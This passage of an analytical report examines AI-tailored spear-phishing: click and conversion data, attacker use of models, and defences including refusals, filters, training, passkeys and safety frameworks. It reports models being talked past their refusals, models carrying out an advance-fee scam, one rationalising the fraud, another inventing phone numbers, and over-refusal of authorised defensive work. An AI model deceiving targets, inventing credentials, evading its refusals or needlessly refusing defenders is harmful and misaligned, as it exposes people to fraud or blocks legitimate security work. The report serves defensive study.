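The last column is only approximate. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, the 3.0% covers only the campaigns that asked for a password, while the 12.5% covers all of them. Fortra's rates for the gaming industry also can't both cover the same emails, because they show 8% of recipients clicking and 16% filling in a form. Rapid7's 61% is based on the assumption that both of its percentages refer to all the executives.

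Even so, the results are all far above 2.35%. The security company NCC Group similarly found, in more than 360,000 simulated emails, that about half of the people who clicked were likely to enter their credentials, whatever sector they worked in. Cisco's 2011 assumption of 50% was a reasonable guess for passwords.

Bethany and colleagues provide the most useful figures here because they compare lures written by GPT-4 with lures written by a professional writer. People who clicked were equally likely to enter data in both cases. If the same is true of tailored lures, click rates are a reasonable way to compare AI with human writers. But none of these lures were tailored, and Czybik and colleagues recorded only clicks.

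Another large dataset comes from *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, a report by Pistachio, which sells phishing training. The report is based on 2.47 million simulations sent over 12 months, and its findings cover the 648 organizations with a complete record, which had 123,692 users. On their first simulation, 1.57% of users gave away their credentials, but the company's summary has no matching click rate and so does not provide a conversion rate.

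The data suggest that the rate at which clicks lead to leaked credentials changes with training. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that clicks fell by 27% and leaked credentials by 41% between the sixth and twelfth months of the programme. People who clicked were therefore about a fifth less likely to give away a password. The two stages covered overlapping but different groups of people, so training may not be the only reason.

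A password is still not money. The conversion rate in the model has two parts:

> q = (share of clicks that yield a password) × (share of passwords that yield money)

If 37% of clicks yield a password, as in Fortra's data, then a conversion rate of 2.35% means that about one stolen password in 16 pays off. That seems plausible, because some passwords are old, some accounts contain nothing of value, and many require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity. However, *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said that MFA was optional at their company. The marketing figure might be close to the truth, but only by luck. Simulations cannot test it because they end when someone enters a password.

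### The payoff and the missing hours

Heiding and colleagues took the $136 payoff from an industry website. The number matches the FBI's figures for 2021, when its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 323,972 phishing complaints and recorded $44.2 million in losses, or $136 per complaint. If the number comes from there, it is the average loss per complaint, not the average gain from a successful attack. People can complain about a phishing message without having lost anything, and most victims of small thefts probably never contact the FBI.

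Individual amounts also vary widely around the average. The FBI separately counts business email compromise, in which someone imitates or takes over a business email account to redirect payments. In 2024 it recorded 21,442 complaints of this fraud and losses of $2.77 billion, about $129,000 per complaint. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs could range from $10 to more than $10,000. At a 10% click rate and the US wage, an attacker would break even with a payoff of about $266.

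The model also assumes that how much a person can lose is unrelated to how likely they are to click. If wealthy people or finance staff are warier, the average payoff from those who click will be lower than the average across all targets.

Finally, the model leaves out all the work after the click, such as trying the passwords, finding something to steal and moving the money. The researchers say this probably makes their profit estimates too high. In their main case, with a 54% click rate and 2.35% conversion, the attacker sends about 79 messages for each payoff of $136. After the cost of the messages and the time spent on them, about $87 is left, or two and a half hours' pay at the US wage. If turning each success into money took longer than that, an attacker who could earn that wage would be better off in an ordinary job.

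Models could also save time on this work, but Heiding and colleagues did not measure that. Their statistical tests cover only the uncertainty in click rates and editing times, and treat the payoff, the conversion rate and the one minute as known.

### Confirmed use by attackers

The model predicts that people who were never worth an hour of an attacker's time, such as Nora Feld, will start to receive tailored lures. Heiding and colleagues expect AI spear-phishing to become the dominant kind among attackers with some technical skill. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear-phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If the prediction is right, the 0.1% share should rise sharply.

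The best evidence that attackers use AI comes from AI developers, who can see what accounts ask their models to do. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described several state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's models. A North Korean group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet had used them to identify experts on North Korea's nuclear programme and other defence issues, and to draft text that was probably meant for spear-phishing them. An Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, had generated phishing emails, including one intended to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built.

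ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) mentions that Google similarly found hackers trying to use its Gemini model to augment their attacks. Google reported in January 2025 that the Iranian group APT42 had used Gemini to research defence experts and prepare phishing campaigns.

These groups did what the agents in the experiments do, but their activity doesn't confirm the economic prediction. They want information more than money, which is why Heiding and colleagues exclude espionage from their model. A state would also have considered their targets worth an hour of work even without AI. Emerald Sleet, for example, was already known for spear-phishing experts on North Korea. In these cases, AI helped experienced attackers pursue their usual targets, and the developers did not publish click rates or say how many people the lures deceived.

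Evidence of criminals doing this to ordinary people is harder to find. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped them run romance scams and offered Claude for writing emotionally convincing messages. These scammers were deceiving individuals on a large scale, but they were already talking to their victims and didn't need an agent to search the web for facts about them.

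A criminal service called EvilToken is closer to the prediction. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, reports that the group, which rents out phishing tools, increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380% in 2026 and used AI to personalize them. That is nearly 15 times as many attacks, but without the starting number, the total could be small or large. The figure also does not separate tailored lures from other uses of AI.

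### Vendors' estimates

Security companies publish much larger numbers, which cover phishing in general rather than particular attackers. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* estimates that AI generated 56% of the phishing emails reported in December 2025 and 40% in January 2026, up from 1% to 4% earlier. The training company KnowBe4 described 86% of phishing attacks over six months as "AI driven" in a press release on Business Wire. According to ITPro, the software company Kaseya cites industry research in which 83% of phishing emails used AI content in some way.

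The estimates all suggest that AI is now common in phishing, which is probably true, since it is also common in ordinary writing. But they measure different things. An email could count as using AI "in some way" if its sender only asked a model to correct the grammar. Hoxhunt's figure fell by 16 percentage points in a month, perhaps because a few large campaigns can change the total a lot.

None of these percentages measures how many of the emails were tailored. A criminal can have a model write one parcel lure and send it to two million people, and all two million will count as AI-generated. The economic prediction is about tailored lures like the one about Nora's viola parts, for which an agent has to find her orchestra first. All three companies also sell products that protect against phishing, so they have an interest in high numbers.

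Surveys of security staff have a different weakness. In the survey that Sataua reports, 44% said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through at their company in the past year. They may well be right that phishing got through, but most would have had no way to check whether the attacker used AI. Kaseya also repeats the 54% and 12% click rates from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues as though they described phishing in general.

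### Why AI authorship is hard to establish

Text from a known model is already hard to recognize, and an investigator usually does not know which model a criminal used. Bethany and colleagues write that detecting text from an unknown model "remains largely unsolved". Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate the likelihood that AI had written each of 381 emails. Claude did fairly well, but worse than at judging whether an email was suspicious. It recognized text from the older GPT-3.5 more easily than text from newer models, so detection is probably getting harder.

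The style of an email is also poor evidence of AI use. A criminal may translate a human-written lure with a model, or edit an AI-written one by hand. A skilled person can also write a polished email without a model, and a detector that treats polish as a sign of AI would wrongly count it as AI-written.

Proof that a model wrote an email would not show whether a model also did the research. A person could have found Nora's orchestra and given the details to a model, or an agent could have done both the research and the writing, and the email might be identical. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the attacker's computer or a record of the attacker's prompts.

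Developers have such records, so their reports are more convincing than the percentages. But each developer sees only its own models, chooses which cases to publish, misses attackers who make their requests look harmless, and can't track those who switch to another model after it bans them. The attacker that Czybik and colleagues imagined runs open models on private hardware to avoid leaving such records. The number of published cases is therefore a minimum, and it may reflect where developers looked more than how common the practice is.

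### What crime statistics can show

Police count victims instead of emails, so their figures should be a better test of the economic prediction. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing rose by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023. But complaints peaked in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so language models cannot explain most of the increase.

Complaints about phishing and spoofing (imitating a trusted sender) fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024, while recorded losses rose from $18.7 million to $70 million. The average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to $362. This would fit a shift from bulk phishing to fewer and more effective attacks, but it would also fit a few unusually large thefts or a change in which victims complain.

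The FBI's counts for those years do not separate AI-written messages from others, or tailored lures from generic ones, and victims who file complaints seldom know which kind they received. Some of the damage from spear-phishing is also counted under other headings, because a stolen password may lead to a fraudulent payment or a ransomware attack months later. If AI had doubled the number of victims of tailored lures since 2023, these statistics would probably not show it.

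## Where the attack can be stopped

A lure about the viola parts can harm Nora Feld only if a model writes it, a mail system delivers it and Nora acts on it. The attacker then has to gain something from her click, usually by logging in to one of her accounts. Defenders can intervene at any of these points, or earlier, by making Nora harder to look up.

### Refusals by the model

AI developers train their models to refuse requests for phishing, but Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email and an honest one may differ only in the sender's intention. For example, an attacker might ask a model for an email telling Nora that the viola parts are ready, with a link to download them, and the orchestra's librarian might need the same email. Stricter refusals would therefore also turn away honest users.

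Research on a person is even harder to refuse, because recruiters, journalists and salespeople look people up every day. The models that Heiding and colleagues used never refused to do reconnaissance. The researchers think refusals tend to be weaker when a model works as an agent, but the models may have complied because the requests looked ordinary. Gemini 1.5 Flash did refuse when Kim and colleagues asked for professors' contact details, but a model that refuses such requests would also refuse a student who wants to find a professor's office.

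Studies from 2024 found that refusals are a weak barrier even when an attacker asks a model to write the phishing email itself. Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tested declined openly malicious requests, but the researchers got around this with little effort. Reuters (2025) found much the same with six chatbots. Grok wrote a phishing email aimed at elderly people as soon as a reporter asked for one. The other five usually refused when the fraud was obvious, but their answers varied from one chat to the next. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told the company what the chatbot had written.

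The most recent comparison across developers concerns a different fraud. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten current models play a seller who offers free furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In the instructions, Squire did not call this a scam or try to defeat the models' safety training. Each model held 120 conversations with simulated buyers, and the buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 (61%). The seller refused in 133 and warned the buyer in 63. The table shows six of the models.

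| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |

Ranking the models by refusals would make Kimi K3 look safer than Claude Opus 5.5, although Kimi took the buyer's money four times as often. Opus seldom refused outright, but it usually let the buyer pay when the furniture arrived, which defeats the scam.

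Recognizing the scam did not always stop a model either. In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages identified a possible scam, and in 133 of these the buyer paid anyway. Sonnet was the seller in 65 of the 133. In one, it reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture, though it had none.

The payment rates are less informative than the refusals because the same model played both seller and buyer. A high rate could mean that a model is willing to cheat or that it is easily cheated. The sellers also did no research on their targets. Still, the test shows that most leading models will carry out a simple fraud when the instructions don't call it fraud, and that models can refuse to do so. Grok wrote the email for Reuters in 2025 and refused all of Squire's conversations in 2026. The tasks differed, but its developer may well have changed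 its training in between.

Newer models do not always refuse harmful requests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It refused malicious tasks for coding and computer-use agents about as often as those models did. These results cover many kinds of harm, so they don't show how the model handles phishing.

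Anthropic also puts separate filters, called classifiers, around the version it releases to the public. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the preceding model, three subjects trigger these classifiers: biology, cyber capabilities and the development of frontier models. An email about viola parts presumably wouldn't trigger them.

Stricter refusals can hinder people who defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of the time across 2,390 conversations from an authorized defence competition. The model with the strongest emphasis on safety refused 19.5% of requests, compared with 6.6% for an open-source model. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Refusals based on vocabulary work poorly against phishing, because security staff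 use these words when writing training exercises, while an attacker can write a lure about a concert without them.

### Monitoring accounts, and models nobody monitors

A provider can also look at what an account does over time. One request to look up a person is unremarkable, but compiling a thousand profiles and then writing a thousand emails might justify a closer look. A sales team could produce the same pattern, so somebody would still have to judge what the emails were for.

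Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught scammers using Claude for phishing and banned them. OpenAI said its investigators look for abuse and cut off violators. Neither company said how many users it had banned, and even that number would be hard to interpret without knowing how many offenders went unnoticed. Reuters also interviewed three people whom criminals had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The three had routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages and draft replies to victims, so monitoring had evidently not stopped them. Much of this work would look like ordinary correspondence.

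This monitoring doesn't cover a model that an attacker downloads and runs privately. The developer may have trained it to refuse some requests, but the attacker can retrain it, and there is no account to ban. Czybik and colleagues produced all the tailored lures in Braunschweig this way.

Big providers can still make an attack less effective by refusing requests and banning users, which can push the attacker to a weaker model. This works only while the models anyone can download are clearly worse at the job.

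### Filtering the message

Language models can help email filters separate lures from legitimate mail. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o how likely each of their 381 emails was to be suspicious, and counted any answer above 50% as a flag. Claude flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI lures from the 101-person experiment, and two of the legitimate emails (11%).

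Oddly, all ten of Claude's misses were ordinary phishing emails, of which it caught 81%. It caught every lure written by AI or by a human expert. GPT-4o did better on ordinary phishing emails than on the other types, catching 69% of them. Claude's high overall score depends on the mix of emails, because 301 of the 363 phishing emails were AI lures that the researchers had generated with the same set of instructions. Claude often gave the sender's details as its reason for suspicion, so it might do worse on a lure sent from a genuine account that an attacker had taken over.

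The bigger uncertainty is the false-positive rate, the share of honest emails that a filter flags. With only 18 honest emails, a filter could easily make no mistakes by luck. If its true false-positive rate is f, the probability of no false positives is

> (1 − f)¹⁸

If Claude's true rate of wrongly flagging honest emails were about 15%, it would have a 5% chance of making no such errors in this test, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to roughly 15%. Claude gave the honest emails an average suspicion score of 15 out of 100 and the AI lures about 80, which suggests its true rate is well below that upper limit. But to show with reasonable confidence that a filter wrongly flags fewer than one honest email in 1,000, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 honest emails without an error.

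Small differences in false-positive rates matter because people receive so much legitimate mail. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them automatically. That leaves about 650 per employee. If nearly all of these are legitimate, a 15% false-positive rate would wrongly flag almost 100 emails per employee every month. People would soon ignore the warnings, or miss real messages if the filter hid them.

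Cost is less of an obstacle. Heiding and colleagues estimated that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs $3 to $9. Screening the 15 million emails that get through at UC San Diego Health would cost $45,000 to $135,000 a month, or about $2 to $6 per employee.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested newer models on a more realistic mix of emails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each caught 88.9% of the English phishing emails, and Grok-3 caught all of them. The table gives their false-positive rates.

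| Language | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| Chinese | 17.1% | 14.1% | 44.7% |
| Hindi | 24.7% | 14.1% | 41.2% |
| Bangla | 30.6% | 12.9% | 44.1% |

Claude did by far the best in English but worse than GPT-4o in the other three languages. The English percentages are consistent with a test of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, in which case 88.9% would mean eight out of nine. Nine phishing emails would be too few to rank the models by how much phishing they catch.

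Two-thirds of the English emails that Claude flagged were phishing. Its precision would be far lower in a real inbox, because precision depends on how common phishing is:

> precision = (d × s) / [d × s + f × (1 − s)]

Here d is the share of phishing that the filter catches, f is its false-positive rate, and s is the share of incoming mail that is phishing. In the test, s was about 5%. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, Claude's English rates give a precision of under 4%, or about 27 false alarms for every phishing email caught. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the filter only adds a warning, but not if it deletes mail.

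Other tests also report high detection rates without false-positive rates. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) states that a detector built by Bethany and colleagues recognized 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails. It is hard to judge from this figure how the detector would perform in practice, because it may also flag many legitimate emails.

Results also depend on the instructions a model receives. When Heiding and colleagues asked directly whether an email was suspicious, detection improved, but Mistral's model began flagging many legitimate emails too. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that decide on their own what to do with an email. Under the worst instructions the researchers could devise, agents fell for more than 97% of the phishing. This is an extreme case, but employers cannot assume that such an agent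 will match its model's published score.

Unlike Claude, the commercial spam filter and threat management system at the university in Braunschweig flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. They explain that the emails, whether written by people or models, closely resembled ordinary correspondence. A filter could have caught many of them by blocking the invented senders' names, but only after someone had identified the campaign.

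The commercial system's figure of one in 3,949 is not directly comparable with Claude's perfect score on AI lures. The lures came from different sources. The Braunschweig senders used domains that suited their stories, whereas participants in the other experiment often found the sender suspicious. The commercial system also has to let through a whole university's legitimate email. A useful test would run a current language model and a commercial filter on the same tailored lures, along with several thousand legitimate emails.

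### Training the recipient

Many employers send simulated phishing and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomized trial of this method on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, using ten lures. Four groups saw different kinds of training after clicking, and a control group saw only an error page.

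Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% interval 5% to 14%). On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. The lure made far more difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

Training that lowers the click rate only slightly does little for an employer if one click is enough to let the attacker in. Suppose that training lowers the rate from 10% to 8.3% and an attacker writes to 50 employees. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them clicks falls from 99.5% to 98.7%.

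More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking a phishing link later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt this explains the whole difference, because employees who finished a static page did no better than those who left it unfinished. The hospital's separate annual security course made no detectable difference. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

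Earlier trials were no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training clicked more often than people who did not. In a smaller study, Lain's team found that training helped a little, but no more than emails warning staff of consequences if they failed again, so being reminded may matter more than the training content.

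None of the lures at UC San Diego Health were written for individual employees, and there appears to be no randomized trial of training against personalized lures. The university in Braunschweig trained its staff with simulated password resets in 2024. In a later experiment there, the click rate on this type of lure was lower, while tailored lures drew clicks at a much higher rate than password resets did. Czybik and colleagues suggest that training works against familiar templates and less well against personal messages. But everyone at the university was subject to the training, so there was no untrained comparison group.

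Tailored lures may also lack the warning signs that training teaches people to look for. In a survey after the Braunschweig experiment, recipients of the tailored lures reported little pressure to click, so advice to distrust urgent messages might not have helped them. Only 19 people completed the survey.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* reports that in the trial by Bethany and colleagues, people who had fallen for earlier phishing campaigns were two to three times as susceptible to AI-written lures, even after awareness training. Employers could give these people stronger account protection instead of another course.

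### Making a stolen password useless

Phishing for passwords works because anyone who knows a password can use it. Passkeys remove this weakness. When Nora creates a passkey for her bank, her phone or computer generates two linked keys. The bank keeps the public key, and the private key stays on her device or in her password manager.

At each login, the bank's website sends a random number, called a challenge. Nora unlocks her device with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. Nora never sees the private key, so she can't type it into the wrong page, and the bank never receives it.

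The browser also sends the device the website's address, and the device uses a passkey only on the site Nora created it for. If a lure takes her to a convincing copy of the bank's site, her device has no passkey for the copy's address. The signature also covers the address, so the real bank would reject a signature made for another site. A hardware key works the same way but keeps the private key on a small separate device that Nora plugs in or taps against her phone.

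Codes sent by text message or generated by an app are weaker. Nora can type a code into the false site along with her password, and the attacker can use both on the real site before the code expires. A code still stops someone who has only an old password.

A passkey works however convincing the lure is. A perfect email about the viola parts might persuade Nora to open a false login page, but her device won't sign in there. In the economic model, the share of stolen passwords that yield money would fall towards zero, whatever the click rate. This holds only if the site stops accepting the password alone. If Nora can still log in with a password, or recover her account through a link sent to an unprotected mailbox, the attacker can target those routes instead.

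Czybik and colleagues likewise regard technical controls as the most reliable protection and recommend a second proof of identity for every critical service. They did not test this. None of the field experiments followed an attack through to an account with a passkey, so the case for passkeys is based on how they work.

### Fraud that doesn't need a password

A passkey confirms that Nora is logging in to her real bank, but it doesn't check whether she should be sending the money. If she were the orchestra's treasurer, an attacker might ask her to pay a music publisher for hiring the parts. She would log in securely and make the payment herself. Business email compromise often works like this, and its average recorded loss is far higher than that of ordinary phishing.

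Checks on the payment can help stop the attack. An employer can require a second person to approve any new bank details, or require staff to confirm them by calling a number already on file. Banks can also stop suspicious transactions. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who took part in the Reuters test, had earlier given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed a delivery fee. His bank blocked the $200 charge.

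Malware is another gap, because a malicious program in a file Nora opens may be able to use accounts she is already logged in to. Czybik and colleagues recommend opening risky files in isolation, allowing only approved programs to run, and giving each employee access only to what they need. Dividing the network into separate parts also limits how far an intruder can get.

An attacker can also win the target's trust over many messages. Squire's simulated buyers show why asking for reassurance is a poor defence. Three kinds of buyer wanted no more than a delivery date, a split payment or something similar, and they paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The most guarded buyers wanted proof of who the seller was, and only 21% of them paid. But several of the models playing the seller invented an identity. Kimi gave 16 of these guarded buyers a made-up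 phone number, and all 16 paid.

The buyers had no way to call the number, but a real person who called it would have found out immediately that it was false. Checks like this work only if they are made outside the conversation, because a model can invent anything it is asked for within it.

A model can also monitor a conversation on the target's behalf. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five models as defenders in 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stepped in during 231 of the scams and raised one false alarm. GPT-4o raised 12 false alarms, Llama 3.1-8B raised 19, and Qwen2.5-7B never stepped in. Because the test included only 60 legitimate conversations, Claude's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Such a defender also has to read private messages, which many people would not accept.

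### Limiting public information

Attackers need facts about a person to tailor a lure, but removing those facts from public view may not make the person safer. Czybik and colleagues found that people in Braunschweig with short profiles clicked on tailored lures twice as often as people with long ones, and concluded that an extensive public record is not necessarily a vulnerability.

Removing some information might therefore achieve little. The largest possible benefit is the difference between the click rates for tailored and generic lures among similar people:

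| Profile | Tailored lures | Generic lures | Most that removal could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 7.2 points |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.5 points |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.9 points |

Removing personal information helps most when a person has little to remove. Someone with a long record would have to delete nearly all of it for a small benefit, and deleting only part of it might just make the phishing easier. This last possibility assumes that profile length caused the difference in clicks, which the experiment could not establish. A better model might also make good use of a long profile, in which case removal would help more.

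Complete removal is seldom realistic. Universities and public bodies have to publish names and roles so that people can contact them, and Czybik and colleagues recommend only that these institutions leave out unnecessary personal details. The search in Braunschweig started from email addresses, so hiding them would have hindered it. Hiding them would help less against an attacker who starts with a name and an employer, especially where addresses follow a standard pattern.

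Heiding and colleagues suggest sorting the public facts about a person by whether they are useful to that person and to an attacker, then removing those that help only the attacker first. For example, a researcher needs a list of publications online but may not need an old page about a hobby. Heiding and colleagues believe most people could remove some facts without losing much, but they have not tested whether doing so reduces clicks on phishing links.

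Nora's orchestra could put its list of members behind a login and leave the concert programme public. An attacker could still write to her about the concert, but might not know that she plays the viola. A single review of last year's concert that names the players would undo this protection.

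## How frontier safety frameworks classify the deception of individuals

Frontier safety frameworks mostly apply when developers test new models before release, whereas refusals, filters and passkeys protect people from models that criminals can already use. A framework might classify the lure about Nora Feld's viola parts as a cyberattack, because it can steal a password, or as manipulation, because it deceives her. Of the frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, Meta's most clearly covers the phishing of ordinary people, but only when it happens on a large scale.

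### From an imagined harm to a test

A developer writing a framework starts by identifying a harm that its models might help cause. It describes how someone could cause that harm (a threat scenario) and lists the abilities a model would need to help. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it promises to act, and chooses tests that show whether a model is near that level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of its main risks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI runs automated tests on each model the framework covers and compares the scores with preset levels. An internal group of senior staff then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study.

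A developer could follow the same steps for phishing. The harm might be millions of people losing money to tailored lures, and the threat scenario might be a criminal who gives an agent a list of names and leaves it to carry out the attack. The model would need to find facts about the right person and write an effective lure. The threshold might be matching a human expert's click rate at a cost of a few cents per message, and the test might be a field trial like the one in Braunschweig. But a developer takes these steps only if it considers the harm serious enough.

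Developers tend to start cyber threat modelling from the worst harms they can think of. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says this modelling typically begins with outcomes such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or major economic damage from data breaches. It recommends studying past catastrophes such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, two malicious programs that spread from computer to computer. A developer that starts from such outcomes will probably test how well its models can break into networks.

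These choices affect more than the company that makes them. Company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI once had an explicit place for spear-phishing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), persuasion was one of four tracked categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated a model's persuasive ability on four levels:

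| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected it to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical person | Biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, "typical scams or spear phishers" |
| High | Like someone able to bring about change across a whole country | Elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of states, extraction of secrets |

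OpenAI compared a model rated Medium to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. The comparison fits the agents that researchers have since tested on real people. This category also included tests of deception and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access.

However, OpenAI allowed the release of any model that it rated Medium or below after safeguards were in place, so a model that wrote lures as well as a typical human scammer could still qualify. An expert-level phishing model might not have reached High either, since OpenAI defined that level by influence over a country. Even the lures in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which drew clicks from 54% of volunteers, were far from convincing "almost anyone".

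In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, explaining that the framework was for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not go through the five criteria for a tracked category one by one for persuasion. The right-hand column below shows how each criterion applies to tailored phishing, based on experiments and crime statistics.

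| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Tailored phishing of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The path to many small losses is clear, but not the path to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Researchers can measure clicks, but seldom the money lost |
| Severe | A plausible threat that would reach the definition above | Very unlikely from thefts of ordinary size |
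| Net new | An outcome that was impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably met, since a tailored lure now costs a few cents |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Losses build up over time, and banks can stop some payments |

Severity is the biggest obstacle. At the $136 payoff that Heiding and colleagues assumed, it would take about 735 million successful attacks to cause $100 billion in losses. Business email compromise pays far more per victim, but at the 2024 rate of $2.77 billion in losses recorded by the FBI, it would take 36 years to reach $100 billion.

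OpenAI's explanation was mostly about politics. It cited its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, and argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the accompanying announcement, also mentions limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of OpenAI's products. The investigations are the most relevant of these measures to phishing, but they start only after a model is in use.

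Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was concerned about another change, which ended OpenAI's requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). This change also matters for phishing because the email-writing model in Braunschweig was fine-tuned for its task.

### What OpenAI's cyber category covers now

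OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating either entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

The text does not settle whether this threshold includes tailored phishing. On a broad reading it could, because the hour of work per target in Herley's arithmetic was a bottleneck to scaling, and agents have removed it. OpenAI also describes the risk behind the threshold as an increase in the volume of existing cyberattacks, and phishing is one of the most common. But the examples of High capability concern protected systems and software flaws, and a phishing email to an individual involves neither.

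OpenAI mentions social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its example is a cyberattack in which the model deceives people when it needs to, so deception matters here as a step towards a larger attack. Long-range Autonomy is a research category, which means OpenAI studies it but has not set High or Critical thresholds for it.

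In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest cyber threshold. The company describes Astra as able, given suitable tools and access, to find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, but this description does not include phishing.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so it is too early to tell whether the framework will include persuasion again.

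### A second OpenAI document brings manipulation back

OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. This framework covers harmful manipulation as well as cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so both documents apply.

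OpenAI uses "harmful manipulation" to mean the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which could in principle describe a phishing email. But its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI sets three levels of ability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand.

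The cyber offence category covers phishing slightly more readily than the one in the Preparedness Framework. It concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, to which a model might contribute in ways such as lowering the barriers for malicious actors and "attack scaling". A large phishing campaign might fit the lowest level, which includes help with active operations that use known methods, but the next level repeats the language about hardened targets and software flaws.

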